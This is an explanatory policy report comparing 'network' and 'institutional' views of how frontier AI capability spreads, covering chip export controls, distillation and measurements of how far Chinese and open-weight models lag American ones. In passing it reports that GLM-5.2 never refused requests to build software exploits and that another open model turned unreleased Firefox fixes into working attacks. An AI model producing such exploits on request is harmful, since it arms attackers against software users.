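# Does frontier AI spread through networks or can institutions control it?

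## What do the network paradigm and the institutional paradigm claim?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the best available at the time. A handful of companies build such models, most in the United States, with several Chinese developers not far behind. After one company shows that a model can do something new, others usually manage it too after a while. Researchers and officials call this spread diffusion, and they disagree about what drives it and whether a government or a company can control how far it goes.

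The network paradigm holds that frontier AI spreads through many decentralised links (people who change jobs, published code, trade), so blocking some of them only reroutes it. The institutional paradigm holds that states and firms can govern this spread through rules on chips, computing power, access to models and intellectual property. Both names are labels for families of arguments. They are not a standard pair, no founding text sets one against the other, and the people who make these arguments mostly use neither name.

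### How developers make a frontier model and bring it to users

Training a frontier model requires advanced chips. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design chips for the heavy arithmetic that AI needs, and a very small group of manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make the most advanced ones with machines from the Dutch firm ASML. A developer then buys or rents many thousands of these chips in data centres. Engineers call this computing power compute and measure it in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-3, a landmark model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that export rules China drafted in October 2026 include 10^26 operations, about 300 times as many, among the criteria for an advanced model.

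Training turns compute and data into a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a large sample of the internet. In post-training, the developer teaches it narrower skills using specialised data and practice tasks that a program can score. Qian, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, cites an estimate by the firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, with pre-training falling from 67% to 7%. This shift matters for diffusion because American and Chinese labs pre-train on largely the same internet text, whereas each has to build or buy its own post-training material.

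Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Some methods appear in papers and published code. Others stay with engineers who have learned from running large training jobs what tends to go wrong, and this tacit knowledge is hard to write down.

Training produces a file of numbers called weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a cheap external drive. Running the model requires loading the weights into chip memory. The best AI chip on the market in 2022 had 80 gigabytes, so a user needed at least five chips just to hold the weights. Copying a model therefore costs almost nothing compared with the hardware needed to run it, and much of the argument about control depends on this difference.

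OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and let others use the models only through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). The developer of such a closed model can monitor what customers do, refuse requests and cut off access. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published the weights of many of their models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further, though, as Shivam notes, they don't always get access to the training data or an unrestricted right to modify and redistribute the model. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control once the weights are out. Outsiders can also copy some of a closed model's capabilities through distillation, which means asking a strong model many questions and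 training another model on the answers.

### Capability diffusion and adoption

The word "diffusion" covers two processes, and much of the dispute conflates them. Capability diffusion happens when another actor becomes able to build what only the leader could build before. Adoption happens when firms, hospitals and ministries use AI, whoever built it. A bank that subscribes to a hosted model has adopted AI but is no closer to building its own model.

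The confusion does the most harm in discussions of China. Brookings, the Washington think tank, describes national programmes such as "AI Plus" that aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. It also reports that the best Chinese models trail American ones by several months or more. Someone who counts factories using AI will therefore disagree with someone who ranks models about whether China is catching up, and both may be right. Qian finds the same confusion throughout the American debate, where people treat AI's inputs, such as talent, data and electricity, or its outputs, such as sales and downloads, as evidence about frontier capability.

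Adoption may still matter more. According to a summary by the asset manager UBS, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses three industrial revolutions to argue that national power depends much more on how thoroughly a general-purpose technology spreads through an economy than on who invents it first. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* applies a similar idea to American policy and urges Washington to ask what the world will "use, trust, and depend on".

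That advice is compatible with tight control over who can build frontier models. A government can pursue both control and diffusion, although Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that the United States is betting on control and China on diffusion. In November 2026 the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published a rule against remote access to advanced American chips. In the same statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it promised to promote the global adoption of American technology.

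### The network paradigm

According to the network paradigm, capability reaches followers through many channels, and one channel can substitute for another. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the cycling term "drafting" for the way a lab close behind the leader saves effort. Such a lab can distil the leader's models, adopt efficiency gains the leader has already proved, and train on the same practice tasks for less money. Its researchers read blog posts about promising techniques, ideas spread from house parties in San Francisco, and spies may steal secrets or the model weights. When an authority closes one of these routes, the follower puts more effort into the next easiest. To be effective, a restriction would have to close nearly all of them, and several are part of scientists' everyday work.

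*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that employment contracts and trade-secret law may stop an engineer from handing over a particular document, but not from carrying methods and general insight to the next job. Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* points to open source and espionage as well as the movement of talent, and concludes that any algorithmic edge will be "fleeting at best".

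Krikorian argues that labs cannot control published models by revoking access, because that power is a term in their contracts with customers, and the people they fear most were never customers. The Hugging Face platform hosts two million open models, many of them small enough to run on a laptop, so "there's no single kill switch to throw". In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicised an open letter in which 35 companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, warned Washington against over-restricting open models. Nvidia has a financial interest in this position because it sells the chips on which such models run.

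In another version of the argument, the restriction itself creates the way around it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, limited exports of chips and model weights by country. It covered the weights of advanced models trained on US-controlled hardware, but exempted weights that a developer had made public. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described that exemption as an "escape hatch" that would push countries that were not among the closest US allies towards open-source models.

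The network paradigm predicts that after an authority closes an important channel, followers soon find a replacement and their lag behind the frontier returns to roughly what it was. The chip trade provides an example of followers finding a replacement, but not yet of their lag returning to its earlier level. In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries when the chips were for a company headquartered in China, but the rule did not expressly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand fell in China and rose in nearby countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top importers of AI chips, with data centres that could sell computing time to Chinese customers. The prediction would be false if an authority closed such a route and enforced the closure, and followers then fell further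 behind and stayed there through several generations of models.

The claim that any channel can replace any other is more plausible for information than for hardware. A new employee brings methods and a download brings model weights, but neither brings chips.

### The institutional paradigm

Advocates of control start from that weakness. They argue that frontier capability depends on at least one input that every developer needs, few suppliers can make and nobody can copy, and that whoever governs such a chokepoint can decide who builds frontier models and when. Compute is the leading candidate. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges that talent, data and algorithms matter but calls each of them "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient".

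The obvious reply is that a clever lab can do more with fewer chips. At the start of 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American frontier models in some respects, and at lower cost. It had trained on H800 chips, a cut-down product that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that such work shows better algorithms can overcome limits on hardware. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote at the time in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls were even more important than before.

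Anthropic argues in its later paper that algorithmic improvements multiply what compute can do rather than replace it, and that labs find them by running experiments, which also take compute. An improvement that doubles the output of every chip adds more for the owner of a million chips than for the owner of a hundred thousand. If models increasingly do the research themselves, the leader's advantage should compound. The argument assumes that the leader also learns of improvements a follower finds, which is a safe assumption if the follower publishes them but less so otherwise.

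Governments as well as companies support this view. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the states which control the chip supply chain can use that bottleneck to discourage unsafe and insecure AI development anywhere. The American rule of November 2026 targets Chinese companies' rental of computing power in South-East Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power. China has also moved to control exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), its draft rules of October 2026 add AI models to a list of export-controlled technologies, and exporters had to start registering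 immediately.

Anthropic predicts that if the United States and its allies close the loopholes in chip controls and stop large-scale distillation, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" over Chinese labs by 2028. Anthropic competes with those labs and would gain from the policy, but its prediction is specific enough to test. It would be wrong if governments did both and Chinese labs were still only several months behind in 2028.

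Both predictions are harder to disprove than they look. Anthropic already attributes the closeness of Chinese labs to distillation and evasion of the controls, so if its prediction for 2028 fails, it could still blame lax enforcement. If the gap widens, an advocate of the network view can say that the replacement channel needs another year. Both sides can also cite the South-East Asian data centres, either as proof of rerouting or as a loophole that took three years to close. A neutral observer would be persuaded by the size of the lag before and after a restriction that actually constrained the labs.

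### The nearest published contrast: Big Compute and Proliferation

The closest match to this pair in the literature is *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation that appeared online in December 2024. It applies the economist Giovanni Dosi's idea of a technological paradigm (a set of shared assumptions about which problems matter and how to solve them) to AI policy. Under the "Big Compute" paradigm, capability grows with computing power, so dangerous models come from a few rich companies with data centres too large to hide. Regulators then have few actors to watch and can use the size of a training run as an early warning of what a model may do. The physical properties of compute also help regulators. Kembery quotes Sastry and colleagues, who describe it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", with a very concentrated supply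 chain.

The rival "Proliferation" paradigm rests on five pathways that weaken those assumptions. Small models come from algorithmic progress. Kembery cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the efficiency of language models doubles about every 8.4 months (range 5.3 to 13). At the central figure, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so it eventually drops below any fixed legal threshold. Regulators miss hidden models because the models fall under the threshold, their makers fail to report them, or they are in another jurisdiction. Augmented models gain new abilities after training, through better prompts, supporting software or light further training. One estimate equates these gains to those from 5 to 20 times more training compute, at under 1% of the cost.

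Kembery acknowledges that decentralised models, which developers would train or run across many scattered machines, were the least convincing pathway in 2024. The marketplace Akash then offered 85 Nvidia A100 chips, while a mid-tier AI company might own 5,400. Open-weight models were already the most advanced pathway. Kembery counted over 350,000 models on Hugging Face, and Krikorian reports two million open models for July 2026. Kembery also stresses that developers cannot take a model back once they have released it.

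Kembery's contrast only partly overlaps with the one between the network and institutional paradigms. Kembery focuses on how much compute a dangerous capability needs and where that compute is located, and says little about migration, trade or economic dependence. Kembery does not conclude that control is hopeless, and the dissertation recommends graded access to models, identity checks for heavy users of decentralised compute, and more care over what researchers publish.

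It also concentrates on models behind the frontier, where "catching up" can mean either reaching last year's best capability or getting closer to this year's. Cheaper training lets more actors reach last year's best, but it does not by itself bring them closer to this year's, because the leader benefits from the same progress and may have more chips to use it on. An old capability can therefore spread to thousands of actors without narrowing the gap at the frontier.

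### What turns on the answer

The most direct stake is whether a country or company can keep a lead in AI. If followers replace each blocked channel, export controls cost chipmakers sales and delay followers by a few months, and a government might do better to focus on AI adoption. If followers can't get around the chokepoints, the same controls could shape the balance of power for years.

For dangerous capabilities, the size of the lead matters less than when the first careless or hostile actor gets them. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, only to selected partners. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. Withholding such a capability has to work only until defenders have finished their repairs, so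 even a short delay helps. Help with a biological weapon is a harder case, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can.

The dispute also bears on how much a leader can slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls on developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but says democracies can slow only as much as their lead over China allows. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks this limit is looser than it seems, because the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not being a few months ahead in research.

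ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the followers. It estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not benefit from the leaders' work. A lab that depends on the leader's work slows somewhat when the leader does, so the channels that make a lead hard to keep may also mean that the leader gives up less of it by slowing down. This holds only while the follower cannot keep advancing on its own, and ChinaTalk and Parrack both base much of their confidence on China's shortage of chips.

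## How long does a frontier capability take to reach others?

Both paradigms make predictions about the catch-up lag, the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and a follower matching it. In 2026 most outside evaluators put the best Chinese and open-weight models between four and eight months behind the best American closed ones. Developers sometimes claim a much shorter lag. The lag is hard to measure because evaluators have to decide which models count as followers, which tests to use, and when two models are equally good.

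### GPT-3 and its followers

The most detailed history is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, in which Ben Cottier traced GPT-3 and eight other models of its generation. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. An equally good open model, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. Meta built it to replicate GPT-3, and researchers still needed approval to download it.

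Cottier concludes that access to compute was the largest obstacle to replicating GPT-3 and expertise the second largest. He estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on compute for GPT-3, counting experiments and failed runs, while Meta spent about $6 million on its replication two years later. A team also needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of weights. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried and failed to replicate GPT-3. DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers, and Cottier thinks they were delayed because they didn't realise how useful such a model would be.

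Even in this well-documented case, the lag depends on which dates one uses. The seven months run from OpenAI's publication to when DeepMind had a working model, Gopher. But DeepMind held back its paper for about nine months, so someone who relied on publications would have seen a lag of at least 16 months. OpenAI had also delayed its paper by about four months, so the lag is 11 months if counted from when OpenAI could have published.

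### How far behind followers are now

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines models' scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight index points. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for the period up to October 2025, was three months and about seven points.

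Those two numbers are weak evidence that the gap is widening. In the earlier analysis, Epoch AI described seven points as similar to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In its 2026 table, the same two models are less than three points apart, so the scores themselves have changed by more than the gap has. The uncertainty interval around a typical leading model's score is also about 11 points wide.

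The lag between American and Chinese models is longer than the lag between closed and open ones. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The two lags differ partly because the groups contain different models. American companies also publish weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and a strong American open model shortens the lag between open and closed models without bringing China any closer. Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed, so they count for China but not for open models. In the most recent estimate for the two countries, from December 2026, the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours put China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests.

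*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking weak cryptography, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before V4 Pro. AISI also tested the models in The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

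AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek was more than seven months behind in the simulated network, where V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

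Newer results show similar lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an analysis from October 2026 that puts GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. In September, Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that had models interpret photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The lag is longer for models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, but Epoch found in 2025 that these match frontier performance within a year.

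### Why the same model gets different lags

GLM-5.2 is a useful case because many people measured it. A week after its release on 16 June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 in mid-April, so Z.ai's claim implies a lag of two months at most.

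The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, disagreed. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall capability as equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by the blogger yaroslavvb, estimated a shorter lag using the Intelligence Index, a composite score published by the firm Artificial Analysis.

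| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, coding | between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Intelligence Index, by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, by AISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks, by CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Four domains combined, by CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack, by AISI | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

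Much of this spread comes from the choice of tests, as in CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's published scores made V4 Pro look about as capable as models two months old, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. It finds the values that best fit all the results, then compares the trend in the best Chinese models' abilities over time with the American trend.

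Under this model, a test that nearly every AI system passes does little to separate the leaders. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result. So the dispute seems to be about which tests matter rather than whether the scores are accurate.

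Chinese developers may train on the public tests or on very similar questions, or distillation may give their models the manner of a stronger model without all its ability. In *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, gleech raises the possibility that Chinese models generalise less well to unseen tasks. CAISI's numbers don't establish this. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, and 41% on PortBench, while V4 Pro scored 74% and 44%. The similar drop in an American model suggests that PortBench may just be harder, and better at distinguishing large models from small ones. Outsiders can't check this because PortBench is private.

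CAISI's two estimates aren't fully comparable with each other either. The drop in the lag from eight months for V4 Pro in April to six for GLM-5.2 in June may overstate how fast Chinese models are catching up, because the assessment of GLM-5.2 left out the abstract-reasoning puzzles on which V4 Pro had done badly (46%, against 79% for GPT-5.5). On seven of the eight tests CAISI reports for both, the two Chinese models scored within about two points of each other.

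Measuring the lag also requires converting scores into months. Companies release models in steps, so a follower rarely matches an earlier model's score exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to estimate the lag. Dating the match by the next frontier model above the follower underestimates the lag, and dating it by the next one below overestimates it. The third way is to compare smooth trend lines. In Epoch's table, for example, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0. Dating the match by Gemini 3 Pro gives a lag of five months, while dating it by GPT-5 gives more than eight.

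Nearly all these estimates measure the lag from the date a company releases a model, although the company may have had it for months. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports that Epoch gives this as a reason to think the true lag exceeds four months. Followers can also delay releasing models, as DeepMind did with Gopher, so the estimates are too low only if leaders delay longer than followers do.

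For misuse, the capability scores are biased in the opposite direction, because CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to develop software exploits. An attacker choosing between a restricted American service and an unrestricted Chinese download may therefore face a much smaller gap than the scores suggest, or none.

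### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

Suppose a follower is always six months behind the leader. The gap in capability stays the same if the leader improves by the same amount every month, but it grows if the leader's progress compounds.

Lyptus Research, as reported by The Decoder, measured the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human. At the frontier, this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and had reached about three hours by early 2026. Open models were about 5.7 months behind, or one doubling, so they could handle tasks of about an hour and a half. If both trends held for another two doublings, a little under a year, the frontier would reach 12 hours and open models six. The lag would still be 5.7 months and the ratio two to one, but the difference in task length would have grown from an hour and a half to six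 hours. Whether open models would have fallen further behind depends on whether one cares about the ratio or about the tasks they still can't complete.

A lag also measures only how quickly followers matched an old capability, and the frontier may have jumped since. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index only 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level, but by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60. AISI warns that its lag estimate of four to seven months does not predict when open models will match the large cyber gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026.

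Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, gives a first indication of the lag. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, those American models gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The assessment does not give the lag in months, and CAISI does not appear to have published a general evaluation of either Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

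Gaps in benchmark scores can be just as misleading if they aren't converted into time. In October 2026, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* cited a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the best Chinese model 3% behind on the benchmark LiveBench, at 81.1 against 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the leading Chinese model 47 points on the Intelligence Index and the leading American one 65, a gap of 28%. New releases and a change in how Artificial Analysis computes the index account for some of the difference. The two tests also spread scores out differently, and neither percentage can be converted into months without knowing how fast the top score on that test is rising.

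Extrapolating from past lags is no more reliable. In June the AI company Doubleword fitted a straight line to the lags on one benchmark and found that it reached zero around 3 December 2026 (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). Doubleword wrote the post partly as a joke and warned that one benchmark isn't the whole picture. Scores from late November support that warning.

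### What a lag cannot show

A lag measures how far a model trails the leader, but users often care more about whether it is good enough for a particular job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that made Anthropic's revenue grow rapidly, whereas nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) counters that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, in ways benchmarks capture poorly. Both could be right, since a business that needs one routine task done cheaply can accept a model that does poorly on unusual ones. Price also matters. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that both models solved every time.

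Models behind the frontier can also do harm. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, then six to seven months behind the frontier, could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

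The cause of a lag also can't be inferred from its length. Bloomberg's analyst doubted that export controls work because of the narrow gap on LiveBench. 80,000 Hours starts from a similarly short lag and argues that the controls have holes, because Chinese firms still get American chips by buying, smuggling and above all renting them. Researchers estimate that China's compute alone would leave it about 13 months behind, and 80,000 Hours credits distillation with making up the difference. A short lag would be expected if networks spread capability despite any controls, if the controls have holes that a government could close, or if they block an input that followers can do without.

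A long lag is just as ambiguous. Meta took almost two years to match GPT-3, and no government was trying to stop it.

Comparing the lag before and after a restriction would help show whether it worked, but only if the change were large. Tom's Hardware suggested in November that tighter rules on renting chips, together with a crackdown on distillation, might stretch the Chinese lag to nine months. That is a projection, and American labs have also sped up, which would lengthen the lag even if the restrictions had no effect. Estimates of the lag for GLM-5.2 alone range from two months to nearly seven. A change of one or two months would therefore be too small to detect unless evaluators ran the same private tests on several generations of models and used the same rule for deciding when one model had matched another.

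## Why is following cheaper than leading, and what sets the delay?

A follower can usually match last year's frontier model for a fraction of what the leader spent, because chips and training methods keep improving. The leader benefits from the same improvements, so the delay depends on how much less compute the follower has and how quickly a given amount of compute becomes more useful.

### Access and performance effects

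*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses two functions to relate a developer's spending on compute to its model's performance. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on hardware prices. A model trained with b operations reaches performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms. Together, these give p = f_a(f_h(i)). As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, p rises for every value of i.

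Each year, it costs less to reach a given level of AI performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance achievable with a given investment also rises, which they call the performance effect. Both effects come from getting more performance per dollar, so the same progress that brings a capability within a small developer's budget also lets a large developer build a more capable system.

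A simple example shows why large investors still get to new capabilities first. A big AI company, a mid-sized firm and a hobbyist each have a fixed budget, and capability X appears once a model performs well enough. At first none of them can afford to train such a model. Efficiency then improves until the big company can, and with more progress the mid-sized firm and eventually the hobbyist can too. By then the big company's models are far better than X requires, so the order of the three has not changed.

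Richer developers can lose their lead on a task when extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer has almost nothing left to gain and everyone else catches up. A frontier lab could lose its advantage this way on one task after another while keeping it on the hardest ones.

Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions that leaders' budgets stay constant and that everyone has the same methods. Leaders' budgets have grown. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Methods have also become more secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4, so newer methods spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies. Both changes lengthen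 the leader's advantage, but a follower who can download or steal the weights doesn't have to pay for training.

### What compute and methods each contribute

The curves in that model are only illustrations. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much compute and methods actually contributed, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of performance was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They fitted the equation

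ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

where y is a model's score, corrected for guessing. The period term captures methods that improved across the whole field, the developer term captures a company's own advantage, and the residual is whatever is particular to one model.

The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times more compute multiplies the odds y / (1 − y) by about 2.2. For the same compute and developer, models from the last of the three periods scored 0.69 higher in log odds than models from the first. Matching that gain with compute alone would take 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times more. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so improvements in shared methods were equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.5 a year.

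At the frontier, this gain was small compared with the growth in compute. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% using nearly 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80 to 90% for the frontier. The extra compute alone would have produced a larger improvement, but GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than other OpenAI models did.

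Methods mattered much more behind the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, with shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributing about equally. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the fall was about 8,000-fold. A country that wants to lead therefore needs a great deal of compute, while one that is content with an older capability can rely on other people's research to reduce the compute it needs.

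Developers' own techniques don't look like a single secret recipe that a rival could steal. Within one company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times more out of their compute than those at the 10th. Some of that variation probably comes from specialisation and trial and error.

The study has several weaknesses as evidence about 2026. It relies mainly on one benchmark, although a second one, on mathematics, gave similar results. Its data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have set most records since. The 80 to 90% figure comes from two models, and the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's guess. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such guesses and still found that compute was the dominant factor.

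The 7.5-fold gain is less certain. The published coefficients imply a gain of only about 2.2-fold for the 122 models from major developers, but about 50-fold for the larger half of those models. When the regression attributes less of the improvement to compute, it has to attribute more to methods, and a few dozen models are too few to determine how much is due to each.

### How fast methods improve

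Other researchers have tried to measure the yearly gain directly, as the factor g by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Kembery's doubling time of about eight months, which corresponds to a g of about 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trained on, to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They treated each year of progress as extra size and extra text, and found the rate that best fitted the data. Their estimate covers pre-training only.

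Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated g at about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that C = k × ln(compute) + b, where C is a capability score built in the same way as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and b is the quality of the methods. They found k = 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But they had only three families, all from Meta, with four models each. Using Llama 2 alone gives a g of 4, using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

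Both of those papers leave out something that helps followers. The first omits post-training, and the second excludes distilled models from its main analysis. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, argues that distilled models should count when measuring how fast others can catch up, because followers will use existing models to train new ones unless someone stops them. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher tracked the smallest amount of compute that had reached it so far. The median level gave a g of 16, and a weighted average gave nearly 60.

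Estimates for individual levels range from about 2 to about 30,000, and one unusually inefficient or efficient model can change the slope of a whole line. Critics in the comments also pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests. When the two models that one critic suspected most were dropped, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Scher's best guess, after weighing other evidence, is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. That critic still thought a g of 3 was too low for catching up, and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year for one level of capability.

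A comparison of two Alibaba models supports a high value of g. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. If that pace held, g would be about 40. But the newer model reasons at length, so it uses more compute for each answer, which offsets some of the saving in training.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and gives a guess of about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It attributes much of the gain to better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. Amodei's guess in 2025 was about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates differ by a factor of ten.

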